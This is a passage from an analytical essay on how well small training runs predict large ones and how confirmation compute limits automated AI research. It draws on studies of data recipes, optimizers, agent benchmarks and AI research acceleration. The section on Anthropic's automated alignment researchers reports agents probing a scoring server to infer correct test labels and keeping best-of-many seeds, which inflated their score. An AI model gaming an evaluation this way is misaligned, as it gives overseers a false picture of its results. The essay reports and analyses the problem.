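The most extensive comparison is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025), which trained models on 25 data recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. It used 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, but stopped the extra seeds early at all but the largest size. It measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two recipes would do better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks.

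Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, using about 2% of the compute. To turn this into a correlation, subtract the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones, which gives Kendall's τ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For normally distributed scores,

ρ = sin(πτ/2) = sin(54°) = 0.81

That correlation is high enough to make small runs very useful for choosing data. However, the 25 recipes included quite different collections of text, and close contenders are harder to rank. Among only the top tenth of a group's ideas by small-scale score, the same relationship gives a correlation of about 0.5.

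How well small runs predict large ones also depends on the benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely predictable even from partly trained models of the final size. Small models solve too few programming problems for their accuracy to be informative. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead requires no extra training, and it raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%.

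Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating the trend from training runs at several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at a single size. The trend lines often crossed, so a better extrapolation method could still improve on these results.

Small runs can also mislead when every recipe uses the same training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a public dataset with a version with more duplicates removed. The original did better at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better when the rate was slightly higher. In practice, a group would tune its large model's settings to the dataset it chose, so it needs to know which dataset is better after tuning.

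They suggest training the small models with a very low learning rate. For one training step with learning rate η, the change in loss on the validation data is roughly

change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²/2

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation data and b measures the curvature of the loss along that direction. At a very low η, the first term decides the ranking. At ordinary rates, the second can reverse it.

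Wang and colleagues tested 23 recipes and found that a learning rate about 30 times lower than usual raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. This is promising for a simple change, but their proof that the method works covers only a simplified type of network, and their main comparison ranked recipes by loss on one collection of text. The method also can't screen changes to the learning rate itself.

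### Optimizers

Gains from new optimizers have carried over to large runs less reliably. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into changes to the model's weights. AdamW has long been the standard, and several papers have claimed that newer optimizers reach the same loss with half the training.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives at model sizes from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that many of the claimed gains depended on a badly tuned baseline. In one widely used recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate doubled its speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size and 1.1 times as fast at the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon, one of the best new optimizers, no longer improved average benchmark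 accuracy (67.0%, compared with 67.2% for AdamW). A fitted trend predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon was best when models trained on up to four times the standard amount of data for their size, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. Loss curves sometimes crossed late in a run as the learning rate fell, so a group that compared optimizers partway through could pick the wrong one. By contrast, Magnusson and colleagues found that partly trained models predicted the best data recipe as well as fully trained models that used the same compute.

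In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the advantage doesn't have to shrink. They derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) as the model grows. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared.

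Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues cite a low estimate of the exponent, with loss proportional to compute^(−0.05). At that rate, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute, so a poor setting that raises loss by 2% can hide the whole advantage of a better optimizer.

Qiu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it may not account for Wen and colleagues' results. Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings for model size, using a trend fitted to smaller models. When they checked AdamW's predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, the loss was within 0.003 of the best they found. They did not report the same check for Muon. By the formula above, the difference between speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 corresponds to about 1.2% of the loss, or 0.03 to 0.04. To explain the whole difference, Muon's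 predicted settings would have to miss the best loss by about ten times as much as AdamW's did.

A third comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), also found that some gains shrink with model size. Optimizers that use only the sign of each update beat AdamW on small models with large batches, but lost that advantage at 720 million parameters. Muon also got worse as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon did not. The best optimizers in that study were AdEMAMix and MARS, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size.

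Just as a bad idea can look good in a small run, a good idea can look bad in a large run that uses the small run's settings. If the gain disappears under those settings, the group should retune before giving up on the idea.

### Autoresearch and its twenty changes

Automated researchers have also produced gains that carried over to a larger model. Karpathy's autoresearch gave an agent 630 lines of training code for a small language model and let it run experiments of up to five minutes each. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers, and its training time fell by 11%.

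This is good evidence that the changes helped as a group, which is what matters when deciding whether to adopt all of them or none. It does not confirm any particular change, because one measured total cannot determine twenty separate effects. The total of 11% could come from ten changes that each save 1.5% and ten that each lose 0.4%, or from two that each save 5.5% and eighteen that do nothing. Some changes may also help only in combination.

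To separate the effects, Karpathy could remove one change at a time from the larger model. This takes 21 runs, including one with all 20 changes, and each estimate has noise of 1.41σ. A balanced design like Chavarro Polania's, with 24 runs that each use a different combination of the changes, reduces the noise to 0.41σ. If the effects don't roughly add up, though, the balanced design's estimate for one change can include part of the interaction between others.

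The larger model was still fairly small, so the 11% gain is weak evidence of gains in frontier models. Karpathy expects laboratories to test the most promising ideas on increasingly large models, which would show the size at which each gain starts to shrink.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic tested nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents on a problem in AI alignment: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each agent had its own workspace and a different starting direction, and the agents could share findings on a forum. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

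The agents' score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score of the trained model − score of the weak model) / (score with correct labels − score of the weak model)

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

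The 0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test set to guide their search. Some trained with many seeds and kept the best model. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which label was correct.

The team therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets for judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

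The production test was less successful. The team took another leading method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original dataset, and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and a different set of chat preferences. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, partly from the strong model's preference between the two responses, then trains on those estimates. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

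That result does not show that the method fails on large models. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, and a gain within the noise could still be a small real improvement. The Anthropic team traced the problem to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak on this dataset to correct the labels. The team suspects it asked for them in the wrong way, since it tried only a one-token choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first. The team also did not test the method that had scored 0.97.

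Small-scale screening can also reject good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in the agents' experiments, but the team thinks they might work with more capable models. A confirmation list drawn only from the small-scale winners would leave these methods out.

### Agents that chose their own model sizes

If the value of small runs depends so much on the type of idea, an automated researcher has to judge when to trust them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) tested this judgment on five tasks about training language models. Under the standard rules, an agent could test its method in three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. Under the flexible rules, it could divide the compute of the first two runs among up to 20 tests, using models of 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters. The benchmark measured compute as parameters times training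 tokens, so a 51-million-parameter run with the same number of tokens per parameter used 2% as much compute as a full run.

Four of the five agents ended with lower scores under the flexible rules. The exception, GPT-5.4, used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and still scored lower.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgment to plan experiments and decide what the results supported. They may be right, but unreliable small runs could have caused some of the losses even with good planning, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. It also covered only five tasks, and newer models may plan better. For these agents, though, a fixed schedule of full-size runs was usually the safer choice.

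### How to settle the question for one type of idea

A group can measure transfer by taking a random sample of ideas of one type, such as data filters, and training each at both sizes. As with reruns at a single size, the sample has to include ideas that lost in screening. Winners alone also cover too narrow a range of scores, which lowers the correlation. The group should retune the important settings at the large size and use more than one seed there, because noise in the large runs also makes transfer look worse than it is.

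Testing about 25 ideas at both small and large scale is enough to tell good transfer from poor. With that many, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.91. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.6 would take nearly 200 ideas, even if the 95% interval around one value only had to just exclude the other. Few groups could test that many with large models. They could compare two small sizes instead, but would then have to assume that the relationship holds at larger sizes.

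A quicker check is to compare small runs with known results. MLS-Bench uses a reduced model size only if it reproduces the published ranking of existing methods. This check is stronger with more methods, since a random ordering would match the published ranking one time in six with three methods and one time in 120 with five.

For optimizers, a group should measure the speedup at several model sizes, retuning each optimizer at each size, because a single correlation would hide the most important trend, which is how the speedup changes with size. A full search over Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters, like the one Wen and colleagues ran for AdamW, would test whether poor tuning explains their result. If Muon's speedup rose to about 1.4, Qiu and colleagues would probably be right. If it stayed near 1.1, poor tuning would be an unlikely explanation for the lost advantage.

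Methods that depend on a particular ability of the model need a different check. Before the production run, the Anthropic team could have measured how often Claude Sonnet 4's preferences agreed with the correct labels on the new data. This requires no training, and poor agreement would have shown that the method needed a better way of asking the model before a large run was worthwhile.

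## How much compute confirmation takes, and how it limits adding automated researchers

A group has enough compute for full-size runs of only a few candidates. Automated researchers make the shortage worse, because they can propose and code ideas much faster than the group can confirm them. The gain from adding more of them depends on how much compute the group needs per confirmed improvement.

### The compute behind each confirmed discovery

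Suppose a group gives every idea r₁ screening runs at a cost of c₁ each, and every apparent win r₂ confirmatory runs at a cost of c₂ each. The share of ideas that pass screening is

q = α(1 − p) + power₁ × p

where p is the base rate, α the chance that a useless idea passes, and power₁ the chance that a real improvement passes. On average, each idea takes c₁r₁ + q × c₂r₂ of compute and yields p × power₁ × power₂ confirmed improvements, where power₂ is the power of the confirmatory test. Dividing one by the other gives

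cost per confirmed discovery = (c₁r₁ + q × c₂r₂) / (p × power₁ × power₂)

and the confirmation share comes from the same terms:

confirmation share = (q × c₂r₂) / (c₁r₁ + q × c₂r₂)

In the machine-learning example, 2% of ideas are real improvements, 5.8% pass screening, and each idea that passes gets eight more runs. On average, an idea therefore takes 1.46 runs and yields 0.0087 discoveries, so each discovery takes 168 runs. Confirmation takes 32% of the runs, similar to the share in the drug-screening plans and well above the 5 to 13% in the genome studies.

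The cost per discovery is the sum of three amounts:

- screening: c₁r₁ / (p × power₁ × power₂)
- retesting useless ideas: α(1 − p) × c₂r₂ / (p × power₁ × power₂)
- retesting real improvements: c₂r₂ / power₂

The next table uses the same tests as the example but changes the base rate and the size of the confirmatory runs. All compute figures are in units of one screening run.

| Base rate | Compute per confirmatory run | Screening | Retesting useless ideas | Retesting real improvements | Total per discovery | Confirmation share |
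|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 14 | 66% |
| 10% | 1 | 23 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 39 | 42% |
| 2% | 1 | 115 | 45 | 8.1 | 168 | 32% |
| 50% | 10 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 81 | 95 | 95% |
| 10% | 10 | 23 | 83 | 81 | 187 | 88% |
| 2% | 10 | 115 | 451 | 81 | 647 | 82% |

When half of the ideas are good, most of the compute goes to retesting real improvements. Screening then saves little: it takes 14 runs per discovery, compared with 16 if every idea gets eight runs from the start. When only 2% are good and all runs are the same size, screening takes most of the compute. As the share of good ideas falls further, the number of runs per discovery keeps rising, but confirmation's share of the compute levels off at 29%.

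If confirmation needs a larger model, retesting useless ideas takes the most compute at a base rate of 2%. It takes more compute than screening once confirming one candidate uses as much as more than about 1/α screening runs, which is 20 at the 5% threshold.

A group in this position could raise its screening cut-off from 1.645σ to 2.2σ, which would lower the compute per discovery from 647 to 521 units and confirmation's share of that compute from 82% to 60%. The group would then have to screen 210 ideas per discovery instead of 115, so this suits a group with plenty of untested ideas.

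It works better to repeat the apparent wins at small size first. Only the nine or ten ideas that pass the eight small confirmatory runs then get eight runs of the larger model. The compute per discovery falls to 260, assuming that every real gain carries over to the larger model. If only half did, the compute per discovery would double with or without the small confirmatory runs.

### Ten times as many ideas

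The number of researchers does not appear in the formula. With 1,464 runs available and 168 needed per discovery, the group makes 8.7 discoveries on average, whether ten or ten thousand agents propose the ideas. More researchers help only if they propose better ideas, design more powerful tests or reduce the compute each test takes.

Extra ideas look more useful if the group also gets enough compute to screen them. Suppose it screens 10,000 ideas once each but can still confirm only 58, perhaps because large runs are scarce. It picks the 58 with the highest scores. If the extra ideas are as good as the first 1,000, 200 of the 10,000 are real improvements, and the cut-off z (in units of σ) solves

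9,800 × [1 − Φ(z)] + 200 × [1 − Φ(z − 1.5)] = 58

The solution is a cut-off of z = 2.69, which lets through 23 real improvements and 35 useless ideas. If the extra 9,000 ideas include no real improvements, the cut-off is 2.54 and only three real improvements pass.

| Ideas screened | Real improvements among the 58 if the extra ideas are as good | Real improvements among the 58 if the extra ideas are all useless |
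|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 0.8 |

With 58 places, the group can confirm at most 58 improvements, and each tenfold increase in screening brings it closer to that limit but takes more runs per added discovery. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 ideas takes 9,000 more runs and adds about 14 discoveries, or more than 600 runs for each.

More ideas can also leave the group worse off. About 43 of the extra 9,000 have to be real improvements to keep the number of them on the list at 8.8. That is a base rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the original rate. If the rate among the new ideas is lower, useless ideas that score well by chance push real improvements off the list.

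The group can limit this damage if it knows who proposed each idea. In the example, each extra 1σ of screening score multiplies the odds that an idea works by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If one agent's ideas are a tenth as likely to work as another's, they must score about 1.5σ higher (ln(10)/1.5) to be equally likely to work.

The ceiling also depends on holding confirmation at 58 candidates. Screening 10,000 ideas and testing 58 in confirmation takes 10,464 runs and yields 23 discoveries. If the group kept its original 32% share of compute for confirmation, it could use the same total compute to screen about 7,150 ideas, test 414 in confirmation and make 62 discoveries. A group that adds researchers should therefore expand both stages, if it can.

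Researchers at AI companies expected compute to be a limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading companies. They were asked to imagine that every colleague had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main bottleneck, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

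The interviewees' estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times faster AI progress with 900 times as much research labour. If progress is proportional to research labour raised to some power, that power is between ln(2)/ln(900) = 0.10 and ln(20)/ln(900) = 0.44. In the example with 58 places, ten times as many equally good ideas multiply the number of real improvements on the list by 2.6, which corresponds to a power of 0.42. The next tenfold increase corresponds to a power of only 0.23. Both powers fall within the interviewees' range, but the agreement is loose, since the interviewees were guessing and the example also gives the group more screening compute. The sample was also small and biased, with only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks.

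The interviewees disagreed about how much better experiments could be. One thought that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose the next experiment. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that abundant AI labour might find more of them.

### Waiting for the screen to finish

If the group confirms the 58 best ideas, it cannot start until the last screening run ends, because that run might change the list. With G GPUs, screening runs of length t₁ and confirmatory runs of length t₂, the whole process takes

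⌈1,000/G⌉ × t₁ + ⌈464/G⌉ × t₂

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next table assumes that a screening run takes an hour on one GPU.

| GPUs | Total time if a confirmatory run takes 1 hour | Total time if a confirmatory run takes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| 500 | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | 2 hours | 11 hours |

Beyond 1,000 GPUs, extra hardware saves no time unless the group can spread one run over several GPUs.

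A fixed cut-off removes most of the wait. If every idea that scores above 1.645σ goes straight to confirmation, a group with 100 GPUs and one-hour runs can have its first confirmed results after two hours instead of eleven. But the group does not know in advance how many ideas will pass. Out of 1,000 ideas, usually between 43 and 73 would.

Wald's test needs an average of 3.8 runs per candidate instead of eight, but it can take longer because the runs happen one after another. If each run takes ten hours, testing a candidate would take 38 hours on average, compared with ten hours for eight parallel runs.

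Delay matters most when researchers use confirmed results to choose their next ideas. Agents can keep working while they wait for confirmation, but they would be building on apparent wins, 85% of which are false in the example. Extra GPUs don't make up for the lost rounds of learning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models plan experiments, notes that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster allows only more experiments per round.

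The wait also limits how much faster a project can go. If confirmation takes a share s of the project's time and extra researchers make everything else a times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / [s + (1 − s)/a]

times faster. When confirmation takes 32% of the time, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 2.6, and no number of researchers can raise that above 3.1. When confirmation takes 82%, the corresponding figures are 1.19 and 1.22.

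### How much evidence a longer list of ideas requires

The case against a hard ceiling starts with the fact that luck is easy to rule out. A Bonferroni correction lets each of N useless ideas pass with probability 0.05/N. The upper tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so the cut-off satisfies

z² ≈ 2 ln(N/0.05)

The number of runs needed to detect a given gain grows with z², so it grows only with the logarithm of N. For a true gain of 1.5σ and 90% power, the exact cut-offs give these numbers:

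| Ideas tested | Runs needed per candidate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | 14.4 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.4 |

With a thousand times as many ideas, each candidate needs only 63% more runs. This alone doesn't remove the ceiling, because the group still has to decide which candidates get those runs, but a little extra screening helps a lot with that decision.

In the example with 10,000 equally good ideas, about 579 score above 1.645σ. If the group runs each of these once more and then picks the 58 with the highest combined scores, the list contains 40 real improvements instead of 23, though the maximum is still 58. Those 579 runs help as much as screening another 90,000 ideas once each.

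The logarithm applies only to apparent gains caused by luck. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 exploits a scoring bug and appears to gain 3σ in every run. A group that screens 1,000 ideas and runs confirmation tests on the apparent wins would accept about one such idea along with its nine real improvements. If it screened 100,000 ideas of the same quality once each and ran confirmation tests on the best 58, it would accept 23 ideas that exploit the bug and 25 real improvements.

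Better researchers can catch many of these faults by reading code, as the editing agent did in the society of 936 AI scientists. Such checks take an agent's time but no training compute, so they are a good use of extra automated researchers.

### Better researchers instead of more

Raising the share of ideas that are real improvements helps the group more than screening more ideas. If 10% of its 1,000 ideas were real improvements instead of 2%, the 58 with the best screening results would include about 34 real improvements, compared with 23 if it screened 10,000 ideas at the 2% rate.

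Researchers could also reject bad ideas before any run. If an agent read each proposal and discarded half of the useless ideas, along with a tenth of the real improvements, the number of runs per discovery would fall from 168 to 98. Those rates are invented, but *TasteVal* offers some evidence that AI models can judge ideas before they are run.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a written description and earlier results from the same project. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models closed about half of the gap between that forecast's error and the unavoidable error from random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

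The benchmark's main test measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments. A model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt has up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

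Jaffe and Sherburn define a compute multiplier as the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the machine-learning group became 2.3 times as efficient, it would need about 73 runs per discovery instead of 168.

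This is strong evidence that better planning can replace some experimental compute, but the benefit may be smaller when results are noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast scoring and little noise, so a researcher could do well without much confirmation. The strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which would produce many false positives on a noisier problem.

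Two other results suggest caution. Regardless of the compute used, the quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is still relevant because many research problems lack a clear score.

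Extra thinking may also replace some experiments. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

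Choosing more carefully among research plans has had a similar effect. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a tree of competing plans and decides whether to develop a new plan or test an existing one. It explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branches as its budget runs out. On 12 AI research tasks, the agent scored 10.3% higher than autoresearch with 50.6% fewer attempts.

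Luck probably does not explain that advantage. Both systems reported their best score, so the winner's curse should have favoured autoresearch, which made more attempts. The result shows that careful planning can reduce the number of attempts, but it doesn't measure how much training compute that saves, because the two systems had equal budgets of tokens, not GPU time.

### More laboratories and larger budgets

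A direct way to test the value of extra researchers is to run more of them on one problem. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a shared archive where teams of AI agents, called laboratories, post reports and read one another's work. The agents looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy started at 70.2%. One laboratory working alone, with access to its own earlier reports, raised this to 78.2%. Three laboratories sharing their reports reached about 79.8% and made progress faster, but used more compute.

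The three laboratories therefore gained 9.6 points and the single one gained 8.0, a small difference given the extra effort. The difference is also uncertain, because a score near 79% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and both results are the best of many attempts on the same benchmark. The single laboratory's best method also improved results on other benchmarks by 3.3% on average, which suggests that at least part of its gain was real.

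Larger budgets also produced mixed results in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), where agents improved a 35-billion-parameter model by changing its training and the software around it. Each agent had $500 of services for each of five benchmarks. Across all five, the agents used between 6.5% and 83% of their budgets. Doubling the budget to $1,000 raised the final score in three of four comparisons, but two of those gains were under three percentage points, and each combination was run only once.

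Compute was often not the immediate limit for these agents. GPT-6 Sol used the least compute and submitted its systems for two benchmarks without completing any development evaluations, although it had enough money left to check its work.

Another agent in the same study relied on a test that was too small. Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself and compared its candidates on six tasks. The best one scored 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the original model. On the full set of 37 tasks, the chosen system scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. A full evaluation of both versions before submission might have shown no clear gain.

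### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

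If the estimate is right, the need for confirmation has not prevented automated research from producing large gains. METR measured the progress of whole models, so ideas that looked good in small runs but failed at scale would not have raised the estimate. But the size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

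There is also little public evidence about where the limits are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has plenty of compute for confirmation, has made confirmation more efficient, or confirms less.

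A doubling of overall progress probably required a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but was not part of the project, uses a simple model in which

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so she estimates that software had to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. With the same experimental compute, that takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). She raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

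If these figures are roughly right, ten times the research labour doubled the pace of progress. That is a large gain, but it also fits the view that the need to run experiments removes much of the benefit of extra researchers.

Anthropic may also have increased its experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share leaves 44% for AI assistance, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it accounts for less than half. The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, so confirming or refuting it would require data on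 the company's actual spending on experiments.

Neither model separates screening from confirmation. It is unclear whether any AI laboratory has published the share of its research compute that goes to confirmation. *RSIGym* reports how much each agent spent but does not divide that total between first tests and retests.

### Why replication deserves so little of a science budget

One published estimate of how much to spend on checking results in biomedical research is far below 32%. In *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could usefully spend about 1.4% of its budget on replications. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had suggested at least 20% at his confirmation hearing for health secretary.

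The estimate rests on the return from replicating a paper:

return ≈ (chance of overturning the paper × later work avoided × cost per paper) / cost of the replication

Later work is measured in papers. A return of 1 means the replication is worth as much as new research with the same money. The return is 0.16 for a typical biomedical paper, with 50 citations over 15 years and an 11% chance of being wrong. It is 7.77 for a paper with 600 expected citations and a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

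IFP calculates that replication would give a return above 1.5 for about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers the NIH funds each year. At $75,000 each, those replications would cost $675 million, or 1.4% of the agency's $48 billion budget.

The NIH would therefore retest about 7% of its papers, slightly more than the 5.8% of ideas that the machine-learning group retests. The two would spend different shares of their budgets on confirmation mainly because a replication costs the NIH a quarter as much as the average original paper, while the group's confirmation takes eight times as much compute as a screening run. If confirmation used only a quarter as much compute as a screening run, the group would also spend about 1.4% of its budget on it.

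That difference arises because a published paper is already a substantial study that its authors have usually checked to some extent, while a screening run is deliberately crude, so most of the evidence has to come later. IFP's figure covers only the additional replications, not the repeated measurements within the original studies.

Confirmation is also more valuable inside a research group than for published papers. 85% of the group's apparent wins are false, compared with IFP's estimate of 11% for published papers. A training group can also drop an idea as soon as it fails to replicate, whereas scientists often continue to rely on a published paper after a failed replication. IFP estimates that citations of the original fall by only about 35% after a few years.

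The value of a replication depends on when it is done. For a paper with 200 expected citations and a 20% chance of being wrong, replication is worth 36% more than new research three years after publication but 29% less after six years, because much of the follow-on work has already happened by then. An automated researcher may build on a new result within minutes, so a late confirmation can lose most of its value for the same reason.

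The group can use IFP's reasoning to decide when to confirm a win. Eight confirmatory runs save compute on average if the chance that the win is false, multiplied by the number of later runs a false win would waste, is more than eight. If that chance is 85%, the false win would have to waste about ten later runs. If each confirmatory run takes ten times as much compute as a later run, that number rises to about 94.
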